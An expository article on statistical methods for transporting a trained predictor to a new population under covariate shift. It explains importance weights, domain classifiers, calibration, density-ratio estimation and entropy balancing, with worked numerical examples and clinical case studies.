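# Importance weights and overlap weights for transporting a trained predictor under covariate shift

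## Using a predictor in a population it was not trained on

A predictor is a rule, usually fitted by regression or machine learning, that uses what someone knows about a case to guess something they don't yet know. Analysts fit it to data from one population, such as a hospital's patients or a trial's volunteers, but often want to use it in another, where the mix of cases differs and nobody has recorded the outcomes. They can reweight the training data so that observations resembling the new population have more influence on the fit. Importance weights and overlap weights are two ways to set that influence, and both rest on an assumption about what stays the same when the population changes.

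In *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) fitted a model that uses age, body-mass index, race, education, history of cancer and smoking habits to predict whether a person will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. They trained it on data from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial that compared screening by CT scan and by chest X-ray. They wanted to know how well the model would perform among all American adults who met the trial's entry criteria. For those adults, they used NHANES, a national health survey that records smoking and education but does not follow people over time, so it contains no later diagnoses.

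| | Source: CT arm of the trial | Target: eligible US adults, from NHANES |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 25,825 | 189 |
| Covariates (X) | recorded | recorded |
| Lung cancer within six years (Y) | recorded | not recorded |

The trial is a sample from the source population, which supplied the labelled training data. The target population, where the predictor will be used, is eligible adults in general. The model predicts the outcome Y from the covariates X. People in the trial were better educated than eligible adults nationally, and less diverse in race and ethnicity.

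### Loss and risk

A loss function L(Y, f(X)) measures how far a prediction f(X) falls from the outcome Y. A common choice is the squared difference. When f(X) is a probability and Y is 0 or 1, the average squared difference is the Brier score, the measure Morrison and colleagues used. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss in some population, so the same predictor has two risks:

R_S(f) = E_S[L(Y, f(X))] (source risk)

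R_T(f) = E_T[L(Y, f(X))] (target risk)

Here E_S and E_T are averages over the source and target populations, and p_S(x) and p_T(x) are the covariate densities in each. Users of the predictor care about the target risk, but they cannot compute it directly without target outcomes.

Ordinary practice deals only with the source risk. Training picks the f with the smallest average loss on source data, and testing on held-out source data estimates its risk, R_S(f). Holding data out guards against overfitting, but the held-out cases come from the same population as the training cases. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out that more data from the same sources will not fix this. Testing on a separately collected dataset is only a partial safeguard, because the same people tend to be hard to recruit everywhere. If the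 sickest patients rarely enter studies, they will be scarce in both datasets.

### Covariate shift, conditional shift and label shift

Dataset shift is the umbrella term for any difference between source and target in the joint distribution of X and Y. Covariate shift is the special case in which the covariates have a different distribution but the outcome depends on them in the same way:

p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), while p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x)

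In the lung-cancer case, this means that two people with the same age, race, education, smoking history and other model inputs have the same chance of a diagnosis, even if only one of them is the sort of person who joins a trial. This would be false if volunteers were healthier in some way that the covariates do not record.

Under conditional shift, p_S(y | x) ≠ p_T(y | x) for at least some x. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) calls this "concept shift" and gives an example from chest X-rays. Before 2020, a doctor might have read certain patches of haze in the lungs as bacterial pneumonia. After 2020, the same patches might mean COVID-19. The images need not have changed, and reweighting the older ones would not help because they were all labeled under the older reading.

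Under label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but cases with a given outcome look the same: p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), while p_S(x | y) = p_T(x | y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia is more common in January but produces the same symptoms in both months.

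Label shift usually causes conditional shift. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a cough has about a 0.8% chance of having it. When 5% have pneumonia, that chance is about 30%. Y given X has changed although X given Y has not, so the assumption behind covariate-shift methods is false here. However, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the label-shift and covariate-shift assumptions can both hold when the covariates completely determine the outcome, because the probability of each outcome given the covariates is then always 0 or 1.

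Which assumption is reasonable depends on how cases entered the source data. Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor of tumour volume from CT images, where an image's brightness depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent. If researchers discard noisy images, selection depends only on the image, and covariate shift holds. If instead patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, then at a given brightness, source patients tend to have had higher doses, and so to have smaller tumours, than target patients. The distribution of Y given X then differs between source and target, even though nobody selected on tumour volume. Adding the dose as a covariate would restore covariate shift.

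A fall in accuracy is not enough to identify which shift produced it. In *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure*, a model from one hospital had an AUC of 0.73 there and 0.65 at a second hospital. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not; guessing gives 0.5.) The two hospitals had similar hospitalization rates, which counts against label shift, but either of the other two kinds of shift could still be present. Some of the gap may also be noise, because the second hospital supplied only 127 patients and 29 events. *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* reports that the AUCs of dengue models trained in Vietnam and tested in Thailand fell by an average of 11% for one outcome and 17% for the other. A model built to distinguish the two datasets had a concordance of 0.84,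 on the same scale as the AUC. This is good evidence that the mix of patients differed, but it does not rule out a change in Y given X as well.

### Positivity

Covariate shift licenses an analyst to learn about the target from similar cases in the source, which is of use only if the source has similar cases. Positivity is the requirement that every covariate pattern found in the target can also occur in the source:

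p_S(x) > 0 wherever p_T(x) > 0

Dockès and colleagues give a clear example of a positivity violation, a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. If sex is one of the covariates, no set of weights can make these data resemble a general population, because there are no women to weight up. Positivity requires the source to include every kind of person found in the target, but the source can also include kinds of people who are absent from the target.

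In the lung-cancer case, the choice of target population avoids much of this problem. The trial admitted people aged 55 to 74 with a smoking history of more than 30 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year) who still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. Morrison and colleagues restricted the survey sample to people who met the same criteria. If they had chosen all American adults as the target, they would have needed to estimate the risk for people who never smoked, and the trial has no data on them.

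In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) make a stronger assumption than positivity, that the ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) is bounded by a finite constant over all x. Positivity can hold even when a covariate pattern is common in the target and extremely rare in the source, in which case the analyst has to rely on a few source observations.

### The same problem as missing data and as transportability

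We can put the two samples in one table, with a column D that equals 1 for source rows and 0 for target rows. Y is recorded only where D = 1. Covariate shift then means that, once X is known, the value of Y gives no further information about whether it is missing.

P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1 | X)

Statisticians say that Y is "missing at random" if the chance that it is missing does not depend on Y once X is known. That chance can still depend heavily on X. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, show that this assumption is equivalent to covariate shift. Existing methods for incomplete data can therefore be used to transport a predictor to a new population.

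*Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues, 2025) uses this reading for Belgian schools. Financial literacy scores are available for Flemish students but missing for all Walloon students. Missing at random then means that Flemish and Walloon students with the same recorded characteristics, including those of their schools, would have the same distribution of scores. This is easier to debate than an equality of densities, because a reader can consider what schools teach and which characteristics the data leave out.

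Source records often lack outcomes for some patients, too. Ulichney and Coston took models trained at one American hospital and estimated their error at three others, whose patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. Some outcomes were laboratory results, such as a raised level of a protein that indicates heart trouble. Even at the source hospital, these results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Assuming covariate shift between hospitals does not account for the missing results. That requires a second assumption, that among source patients with the same X, those who got the test are like those who did not.

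Statisticians call this problem transportability, which *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) defines as extending statistical findings from a source population to a target population. Computer scientists more often call it domain adaptation. Usage is not quite settled. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) reserve "transportability" for a target separate from the source, such as a model developed on Manchester hospital patients and then used in general practice. Using the same model in all British hospitals would be "generalisability", because that population includes the Manchester patients. By their definition, the lung-cancer case looks more like generalisability, although Morrison and colleagues list it under transportability. Both transportability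 and generalisability require covariate shift and positivity to hold.

### Refitting a predictor and assessing one

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) distinguishes two tasks that are easy to confuse because both use the same weights.

One option is to tailor the predictor to the target. The analyst uses the weights in fitting to choose, from some class of models, the f that minimizes R_T(f). This requires the training data and the freedom to refit.

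The weights can also be used to estimate how accurate a predictor will be in the target. Here f is fixed, and the analyst estimates R_T(f) by applying the weights to the losses on source test cases. A hospital that buys a finished risk score can use the weights only for this purpose, and it needs labelled source cases on which to run the score. Steingrimsson and colleagues stress that the method works even for a poor model that misses the true relation between X and Y, as long as that relation is the same in source and target.

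Weights can be useful for estimating a predictor's error in a new population even when they are useless for refitting it. A predictor that needs no refitting may still have a very different average error in the new population.

### Why the mix of covariates matters when Y given X is the same

If the outcome depends on the covariates in the same way everywhere, it is tempting to conclude that a change in their mix should do no damage. For assessment, at least, that is wrong for a simple reason. Let m(x) be the expected loss of a fixed predictor among people with covariates x. Under covariate shift m(x) is the same in both populations, but the risks average it differently:

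R_S(f) = ∫ m(x) p_S(x) dx and R_T(f) = ∫ m(x) p_T(x) dx

Suppose a predictor errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. Its error rate is 8% in a source population with 80% younger patients and 15.5% in a target population with 30%, even though it is just as good for any given patient. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a covariate like age a "prediction error modifier". The error rate changes in this way even for a predictor that has learned the true relation perfectly, because some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'.

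When a model is refitted, the mix of covariates matters if the model cannot follow the true relation everywhere. A fitting procedure minimises total loss over the training cases, so such a model follows the relation most closely where most of those cases are. The curve 1 + x + 0.5x², around which Steingrimsson and colleagues simulate outcomes, can illustrate this. For inputs spread evenly from 0 to 5, the best straight line is about 3.5x − 1.1, which is never off by much more than 2 in that range. At x = 9, however, the line gives 30.4, while the curve gives 50.5. A line fitted to the same curve over inputs from 5 to 10 gives 50.4 at x = 9, but about −18 at x = 1, where the true value is 2.5. Real sources and targets overlap far more than these two ranges do, but a line fitted mostly to low values will still fit them better than high ones.

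A model with a squared term could recover the whole curve from either range, given enough data. Dockès and colleagues simulated target patients who were older than the source patients, and found that a flexible classifier transferred well and a linear one did not. The preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) makes the general point that covariate shift is not an issue if the conditional model is true. Statisticians call a model class misspecified if it does not contain the true relation, and most models in use are misspecified to some degree.

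Weighting as a remedy for covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which later authors also cite for the concept of covariate shift. Shimodaira proved that in large samples the density ratio r(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) is the best weight when the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best when it is correct.

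## Importance weights

The density ratio r(x) is the share of people with covariates x in the target population divided by their share in the source population. If they make up 4% of the target and 2% of the source, each of them in the source data gets a weight of 2.

### A three-cell example

Suppose age is the only covariate and comes in three bands, or cells. The source population is mostly young and the target population is mostly old.

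| Cell | Source share | Target share | Density ratio r | Rows in a source sample of 1,000 | Total weight of those rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (under 50) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 700 | 100 |
| B (50 to 69) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 250 | 300 |
| C (70 and over) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 | 50 | 600 |

The weights add up to 1,000, the number of rows, but 5% of the rows account for 60% of the total. One person in cell C has as much weight as 84 people in cell A.

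Now take a fixed predictor that errs on 10% of people in A, 20% in B and 30% in C. Its error rate is 13.5% in the source and 25% in the target. An analyst who has outcomes only for the source can still arrive at the second figure by weighting the source errors:

0.70 × 0.143 × 10% + 0.25 × 1.2 × 20% + 0.05 × 12 × 30% = 25%

In each cell the source share cancels, which leaves the target share.

### The weighting identity

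The same cancellation works for any covariates, including continuous ones. Let g(X, Y) be any quantity that depends on a person's covariates and outcome, such as the loss of a fixed predictor. Its target average is

E_T[g(X, Y)] = ∫∫ g(x, y) p_T(y | x) p_T(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ g(x, y) p_S(y | x) p_T(x) dy dx (by covariate shift)

= ∫∫ g(x, y) p_S(y | x) r(x) p_S(x) dy dx (by positivity)

= E_S[r(X) g(X, Y)]

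Under covariate shift, we can replace the target's unobserved distribution of Y given X with the source's. Positivity means that p_S(x) is never zero where p_T(x) is above zero, so we can write p_T(x) as r(x) p_S(x). *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) states the result for every function g with a finite average. Setting g = 1 shows that r(x) averages exactly 1 over the source.

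Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace the idea to importance sampling, a technique from the early 1950s for computing averages over a distribution that is hard to sample from. The statistician draws from an easier distribution and weights each draw by the ratio of the two densities. The statistician can choose an easier distribution that keeps these ratios moderate, but someone transporting a predictor cannot choose the source population.

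The covariate-shift step requires the whole distribution of Y given X to match, at least if g is a loss. Steingrimsson and colleagues point out that equal conditional means are not enough to transport a mean squared error. If outcomes in the target were noisier around the same mean, the predictor's mean squared error would be higher there, and no weighting of the source errors would show the increase. They also observe that X may need to include more covariates than the predictor uses. A hospital might want a risk score based on five routine measurements but also need income and smoking history in X to make the covariate-shift assumption plausible. The weights can then depend on all seven covariates.

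On positivity, Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) note in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* that a target case with no source density would need a weight with a zero denominator. This failure is easy to miss in practice because analysts compute weights only for source rows, none of which has a zero denominator. Suppose cell C were empty in the source but still made up 60% of the target. The weighted sum would cover only A and B and would come to 7% instead of 25%. The weights would average 0.4 instead of 1, which is a clue, but many analysts rescale their weights to average 1 and would then get 17.5%, which is plausible but wrong.

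### From the density ratio to the inverse odds

The formula for r(x) contains two densities, which are hard to estimate when there are many covariates. Bayes's rule removes them. Put the source and target samples in one table, let π be the target's share of the rows, and let p(x) be the density of the covariates in the whole table. The overlap score e(x) is the probability that a row with covariates x comes from the source. Then

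p_T(x) = (1 − e(x)) p(x) / π

p_S(x) = e(x) p(x) / (1 − π)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels p(x):

r(x) = [(1 − π)/π] × [(1 − e(x))/e(x)]

The second factor is called the inverse-odds weight because e/(1 − e) is the odds that a row comes from the source. Bickel and colleagues stress that this form helps in practice because the analyst has to model only the probability of a binary variable instead of a distribution over many covariates. Any method that predicts a binary label can estimate e(x).

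The inverse odds are the right weights when the target is separate from the source, but sometimes the source is part of the target. Bickel and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants a model for all applicants but knows who repaid only among those it lent to. The weight is then proportional to 1/e(x), where e(x) is the probability that an applicant got a loan. The two weightings can differ a good deal. In the three-cell example with samples of equal size, a person in C counts 84 times as much as a person in A under the inverse odds, but only 11 times as much under 1/e(x).

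### The sampling constant

The factor (1 − π)/π is the number of source rows divided by the number of target rows. It reflects how much data the analyst happened to collect and has nothing to do with how the populations differ. Here are the overlap scores and inverse odds in the three-cell example for 1,000 source rows and two sizes of target sample:

| Cell | e, with 1,000 target rows | Inverse odds | e, with 200 target rows | Inverse odds |
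|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | 0.143 | 0.972 | 0.029 |
| B | 0.455 | 1.2 | 0.806 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.077 | 12 | 0.294 | 2.4 |

With the smaller target sample, every row is more likely to have come from the source, so all the inverse odds are a fifth as large. Multiplying them by 1,000/200 = 5 recovers r. In the lung-cancer case, with 25,825 people from the trial and 189 from the survey, the multiplier is about 137.

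Steingrimsson and colleagues prove a related result for source and target samples that researchers collect separately. If the source sample contains a fraction a of the source population and the target sample contains a fraction b of the target population, the inverse odds in the data equal the inverse odds in the two populations combined, multiplied by b/a. Investigators rarely know a or b, so they cannot calculate the population odds, but they don't need to, because b/a is the same for every x and cancels. This depends on simple random sampling. If a survey of the target population deliberately oversamples older people, b varies with age and does not cancel, so the analyst also has to use the survey's sampling weights.

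A constant factor in the weights does not affect the fitted model, because multiplying a function by a positive number does not move its minimum. The exception is a fit that adds another term to the loss. Penalised regression, for example, minimises the weighted loss plus λ times a penalty on large coefficients, so shrinking all the weights has the same effect as raising λ. If the lung-cancer researchers used raw inverse odds in such a fit and kept λ fixed, the penalty would be 137 times as strong as they intended.

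Software differs in whether multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the fit. glmnet, an R package for penalised regression, rescales the weights to add up to the number of rows, which removes the constant. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, several estimators do depend on the scale of the weights, according to its glossary. It is safer to divide the weights by their average before fitting and to choose the penalty strength λ after weighting.

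### Weighted empirical risk minimisation

Importance weighting changes only the average that training minimises. Over a class F of candidate predictors and n source rows, the analyst solves

f_w = argmin over f in F of (1/n) Σ r(x_i) L(y_i, f(x_i))

The weighted average on the right is an unbiased estimate of the target risk R_T(f) by the weighting identity, provided that r is known. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) contrasts this with the unweighted average, which is biased under covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues add that the estimate is unbiased for each fixed predictor. The minimum, however, tends to underestimate the chosen predictor's target risk, because that predictor was selected for its low training loss. Minimising a training loss causes this kind of underestimate with or without weights.

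Training requires the minimiser of the weighted loss to be close to the minimiser of the expected loss in the target population, and Shimodaira's result guarantees this in large samples. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, warn that the weighted fit can still be unstable in samples of realistic size, which is unsurprising when 50 rows have most of the weight.

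For squared loss and a linear model the solution has a closed form. If H is the matrix of covariates, y the vector of outcomes and W a diagonal matrix with the weights on its diagonal, the coefficients are

θ_w = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀWy

Setting all the weights to 1 gives ordinary least squares.

The simplest linear model predicts the same number for everyone. Suppose the average outcome is 10 in cell A, 20 in B and 40 in C. With plenty of data, the unweighted fit is the source mean, 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.05 × 40 = 14. The weighted fit is the target mean, 0.10 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.60 × 40 = 31. Excluding noise in the outcomes, weighting reduces the average squared error in the target from 418 to 129 but raises it in the source from 54 to 343.

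### How a learner uses the weights

Most learning methods minimise a sum of losses, one for each row, and the weight multiplies the row's loss. Giving a row a weight of 12 therefore has the same effect as entering it twelve times. Scikit-learn's glossary explains its weights this way, although as of version 1.8 some of its estimators behave differently. A weight of 0.14 also multiplies the loss, but it cannot be read as a number of copies. Software differs in whether settings that count rows use the weights. If a decision tree requires at least 10 observations in each leaf, ten rows from cell C, each with a weight of 12, might count as 10 or as 120.

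Other methods maximise a likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed outcomes. Bickel and colleagues reason that r(x) is the number of times, on average, that a source row with covariates x would have appeared if the source had followed the target distribution. Since the likelihood of independent observations is a product, r(x) appearances contribute

p(y | x; θ)^r(x)

The weight r(x) is an exponent here. Taking the negative logarithm turns it into a factor, r(x) × (−log p(y | x; θ)), which gives the earlier weighted loss with the negative log-likelihood as L.

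If the model is Gaussian, with outcomes that scatter around f(x) with variance σ², the weight also has a reading as a noise level. Raising the normal density to the power w_i gives

exp(−(y_i − f(x_i))² / 2σ²)^(w_i) = exp(−(y_i − f(x_i))² / (2σ²/w_i))

apart from factors that do not involve f. The right-hand side belongs to a normal distribution with variance σ²/w_i. In the three-cell example the model treats outcomes in C as having a twelfth of the usual variance and outcomes in A as having seven times the usual variance, so it follows the former closely and the latter loosely.

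Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues used this form to weight BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), a method that sums many small decision trees and gives an uncertainty range for each prediction. The BART program described in *Package {dbarts}* (Dorie, Chipman and McCulloch, 2026) already defines its weights this way, as divisors of the noise variance.

The lower noise variance for people over 70 serves only to make their rows count more, and doesn't reflect a belief that their outcomes are less noisy. A Bayesian model still uses that variance to compute its uncertainty. If the model estimates a separate mean for each cell and the weights average 1, the 50 people in C count as 600, and the posterior standard deviation of their mean is too small by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12. An analyst who reports intervals from a weighted Bayesian fit needs to correct for this or get the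 intervals in some other way.

### Target averages and individual predictions

The weighting identity concerns averages over the target population. Weighting does not change the true mean outcome at a given x, which under covariate shift is the same in both populations. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues distinguish the two in their study of Belgian students. The average financial literacy score in Wallonia depends on the mix of students there, so estimating it from Flemish scores requires adjusting for that mix. But the expected score of one Walloon student with known characteristics does not depend on who else lives in Wallonia, so they conclude that weighting offers no direct benefit for predicting an individual's score.

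This is right for a model that can represent the true relation. Suppose the model in the three-cell example has a separate mean for each cell. All the rows in a cell have the same weight, so the weights cancel, and the fitted mean for C is the plain average of its 50 outcomes with or without weights. The weights add no information about people over 70.

The one-number model does change, from 14 to 31, which is closer to the true mean of 40 in C and further from the true mean of 10 in A. This model ignores age, and the overall mean outcome differs between the two populations. The same thing happens with the hospital score that leaves out income and smoking history. Even if the score can fit any relation between its five measurements and the outcome, that relation can differ between source and target, because source and target patients with the same measurements may differ in income and smoking.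 Weights based on all seven covariates then move the fit towards the relation in the target.

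## Estimating the weights without target outcomes

The density ratio depends only on the covariates, so an analyst can estimate it from a sample of covariates from each population, without outcomes. The analyst uses the source outcomes later, to fit or assess the predictor.

### The domain classifier

A common approach is to fit a domain classifier, a model that tells source rows from target rows by their covariates. The full procedure has seven steps:

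1. Put the source and target rows in one table and remove the outcomes.
2. Label each row by its origin, 1 for source and 0 for target.
3. Split the table into, say, five folds with the same mix of source and target rows in each.
4. Fit the classifier on four folds and use it to score the fifth. Repeat until every source row has an overlap score e(x) from a classifier that was fitted without it.
5. Convert each score to the inverse odds, (1 − e)/e.
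6. Multiply by the number of source rows divided by the number of target rows.
7. Divide the weights by their average.

Step 4 matters because a flexible classifier can memorise its training rows. It then gives every source row a score near 1, and so a weight near zero, whatever the covariates are. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) lists this kind of overfitting among the reasons estimated weights differ from the true ratios. Skipping the folds is tempting when samples are small. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which tries importance weighting as one way to recalibrate language models that grade answers, skips the folds and discloses this. Its classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which limits memorising but does not rule it out.

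Step 6 is correct only if the classifier was trained on the samples in their actual proportions. Many programs can instead give the two classes equal total weight during fitting, and *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of online advertising, uses equal class priors for its classifier. In either case, the odds estimate the density ratio directly, so applying step 6 would be a mistake.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

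A domain classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the rows with a score of 0.9 come from the source. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can separate the populations well without being calibrated. Because the weights are computed from the values of the scores, a high AUC doesn't guarantee that the weights are accurate.

In the three-cell example with 1,000 rows in each sample, the inverse odds should be 0.14, 1.2 and 12. If an overconfident classifier squares these odds, or an underconfident one takes their square root, the cells stay in the same order.

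| Classifier | AUC | Weights in A, B and C before step 7 | Share of weight in C | Estimated target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.87 | 0.14, 1.2, 12 | 60% | 25.0% |
| Overconfident | 0.87 | 0.02, 1.4, 144 | 95% | 29.5% |
| Underconfident | 0.87 | 0.38, 1.1, 3.5 | 24% | 18.7% |

Errors in the score do the most harm where the score is close to zero. If the score is too low by 0.03, the weight rises from 12 to about 20 in cell C, but only from 0.14 to 0.18 in cell A.

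The usual ways of training a classifier do not focus on getting the large weights right. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) shows that every classification loss implies a particular measure of error in the estimated ratio. For logistic regression with samples of equal size, the penalty for a small error in the ratio is proportional to the squared error divided by r(1 + r). The penalty for a given absolute error is therefore about 950 times as large at r = 0.14 as at r = 12, although both errors distort a weighted average equally. Zellinger designed losses that prioritize accuracy at large ratios and used the resulting weights to choose settings for 11 domain-adaptation algorithms. With importance-weighted validation, these weights led to better choices than those from the standard losses on two of three datasets.

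A more common remedy is to recalibrate the scores by fitting a simple increasing curve that maps them to the observed share of source rows, using rows the classifier did not train on. Random forests and neural networks need this more often than a well-specified logistic regression.

### Fitting the ratio directly

Other methods skip the classifier and fit an estimate r̂(x) of the density ratio itself. They differ in what they minimise.

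Kernel mean matching minimises the squared distance

‖E_S[r̂(X) K(X, ·)] − E_T[K(X, ·)]‖²

K is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The method centres a copy of the kernel on each row's covariates, then looks for weights that make the weighted average of the source copies match the average of the target copies. Kimura and Hino explain that with a Gaussian kernel, this aligns all the moments of the two distributions (means, variances and so on).

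KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target density and the reweighted source density:

∫ p_T(x) log[p_T(x) / (r̂(x) p_S(x))] dx = constant − E_T[log r̂(X)]

The constant does not involve r̂, so the analyst only has to maximize the average of log r̂ over the target rows. Constraining r̂ to average 1 over the source rows keeps it from growing without limit.

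Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error in the ratio, averaged over the source:

½ ∫ (r̂(x) − r(x))² p_S(x) dx = ½ E_S[r̂(X)²] − E_T[r̂(X)] + constant

We can minimise this squared error without knowing r, because when we expand the square, r appears next to r̂ only in the product r(x) p_S(x), which is p_T(x). The two averages that involve r̂ are easy to estimate from the samples. Least squares also penalises an absolute error equally at every value of r, so it gives more weight to errors at large ratios than logistic regression does.

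If r̂ can take a separate value in each cell of the three-cell example, all these methods and the domain classifier estimate it as the cell's target share divided by its source share. Their estimates differ when there are too many covariate patterns to tabulate and the analyst has to assume a shape for r̂. All of them become inaccurate when the source and target populations are very different. Kimura and Hino describe a partial remedy called telescoping, which constructs a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, estimates the ratio between each adjacent pair and multiplies the results.

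### Balancing weights and published summaries

Balancing weights have a more modest aim than recovering the whole ratio. The analyst picks some functions of the covariates, Φ(x), such as age, age squared and an indicator for smoking, and requires their weighted source means to equal their target means exactly. Usually many sets of weights satisfy this. Entropy balancing takes the set closest to equal weights by minimising

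Σ n p_i log(n p_i) subject to p_i > 0, Σ p_i = 1 and Σ p_i Φ(x_i) = the target mean of Φ

where p_i is the weight of source row i. The solution has p_i proportional to exp(λᵀΦ(x_i)), with λ chosen to make the means match.

Kimura and Hino warn that matching a finite number of moments may not recover the true density ratio, even with unlimited data. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* explains that entropy balancing is still doubly robust, meaning that it gives a consistent estimate of the target's mean outcome if either the log of the density ratio or the expected outcome is linear in Φ.

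In the three-cell example, suppose the cells are numbered 1, 2 and 3 and the weights are chosen to match only the mean cell number, which is 2.5 in the target. Entropy balancing then gives the cells 9.3%, 31.4% and 59.3% of the weight, when the correct shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The estimated error rate is still exactly right, at 25%, because the predictor's error rate rises by ten points from each cell to the next. The mean outcomes of 10, 20 and 40 do not lie on a line, so their weighted average is 30.9 instead of 31. For estimates of a predictor's target risk, the expected loss has to be linear in Φ, and it is often a more complicated function of the covariates than the outcome is.

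An analyst can also estimate the weights with a classifier and then balance them. A classifier's weights generally leave some imbalance in any given feature, so *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) adjusts an estimated ratio until the means of chosen features match. For a single feature, this adjustment has a unique solution if the mean to be matched lies strictly inside the feature's range in the data being weighted. The range matters because weighting cannot, for example, raise a sample's average age above the age of its oldest member.

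Entropy balancing needs only the target means, so it works when a hospital will release a table of averages but no patient records. However, it balances only the averages the hospital chooses to include. If the populations differ in how two covariates are related, and the table gives only a separate average for each, the weights cannot correct the difference.

*Transportable inference* proposes a method for this situation. The analyst specifies a model for the density ratio, which may include interactions missing from the table, and estimates its parameters by requiring the weighted source to reproduce the published means. The model can have at most one more parameter than there are published means. The method allows for sampling error in the means by letting the fitted values differ from the published ones, with a penalty that grows with the size of the target sample. Any means not needed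 to estimate the parameters can be used to test the model.

In simulations where the ratio depended on an unpublished interaction, 95% confidence intervals from entropy balancing contained the true target mean of a continuous outcome in 66% to 89% of runs. Intervals from the new method contained it in 93% to 95% of runs when the method used the correct form for the ratio. With a wrong form, the new method was about as biased as entropy balancing.

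The same work includes a test on American breast-cancer records, with 3,140 patients from a high-income group as the source and 1,395 from a low-income group as the target. It used only summaries of six covariates from the target. Entropy balancing moved the estimated two-year mortality towards the target's actual mortality but left a gap, which nearly closed when an interaction between tumour size and age was added to the ratio model. The model-checking test rejected two other interactions but not this one (p = 0.26). Passing is weak support, because with seven published means and seven parameters the test had only one degree of freedom. The agreement with the actual mortality is more persuasive, but an analyst without target outcomes could not check it.

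### Which covariates to include

Leaving out a variable that affects the outcome and differs between the populations breaks the covariate-shift assumption and causes a bias that more data will not remove. Suppose the 30% error rate in cell C combines a 50% rate for smokers with a 20% rate for non-smokers, and a third of the people in C smoke in the source but two thirds do in the target. The predictor's error in the target is then 40% in C and 31% overall, but weights based on age alone still give an overall estimate of 25%.

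Including every available variable can make the weighted error rate much noisier. Suppose each person's blood sample went through one of two laboratory machines, and the choice of machine has no bearing on age, the outcome or the predictor's errors. Machine 2 handled 5% of source samples and 95% of target samples, so this variable would be extremely useful to a domain classifier for telling the two apart. The weight for someone in cell C whose sample went through machine 2 would be 12 × 19 = 228. In a source sample of 1,000, we would expect two or three such people, and they would carry 57% of the total weight. The weighted error rate would still be right on average, but it would depend mostly on how the predictor did on those two or three people.

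Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2022), in *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, proved a version of this for trials reweighted to estimate a treatment's average effect in a new population. Adding a covariate whose distribution differs between the populations but which does not change the effect increases the variance, and larger differences increase it more. They also found that including a covariate that changes the effect but has the same distribution in both populations improves precision, because weighting on it evens out chance differences between the samples.

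Irrelevant covariates can multiply a fitted predictor's excess risk, which is its target risk above the best achievable in its class. Suppose a covariate is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and has density 1 + τ(2x − 1) in the target, where τ measures the strength of the shift. The average squared density ratio is then 1 + τ²/3. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that, in a simple model, each independent, irrelevant covariate of this kind multiplies the main term of the excess risk by that factor. At τ = 0.9 the factor is 1.27, which is tolerable for one covariate, but ten such covariates multiply the main term by about 11.

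It is therefore better to choose covariates by how well they predict the outcome, which the analyst observes in the source data. Choosing them by how well they help the domain classifier is a mistake, since it would select the laboratory machine first. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) reports experiments in which selecting features before estimating the weights often beat using the true weights on all features, by large margins.

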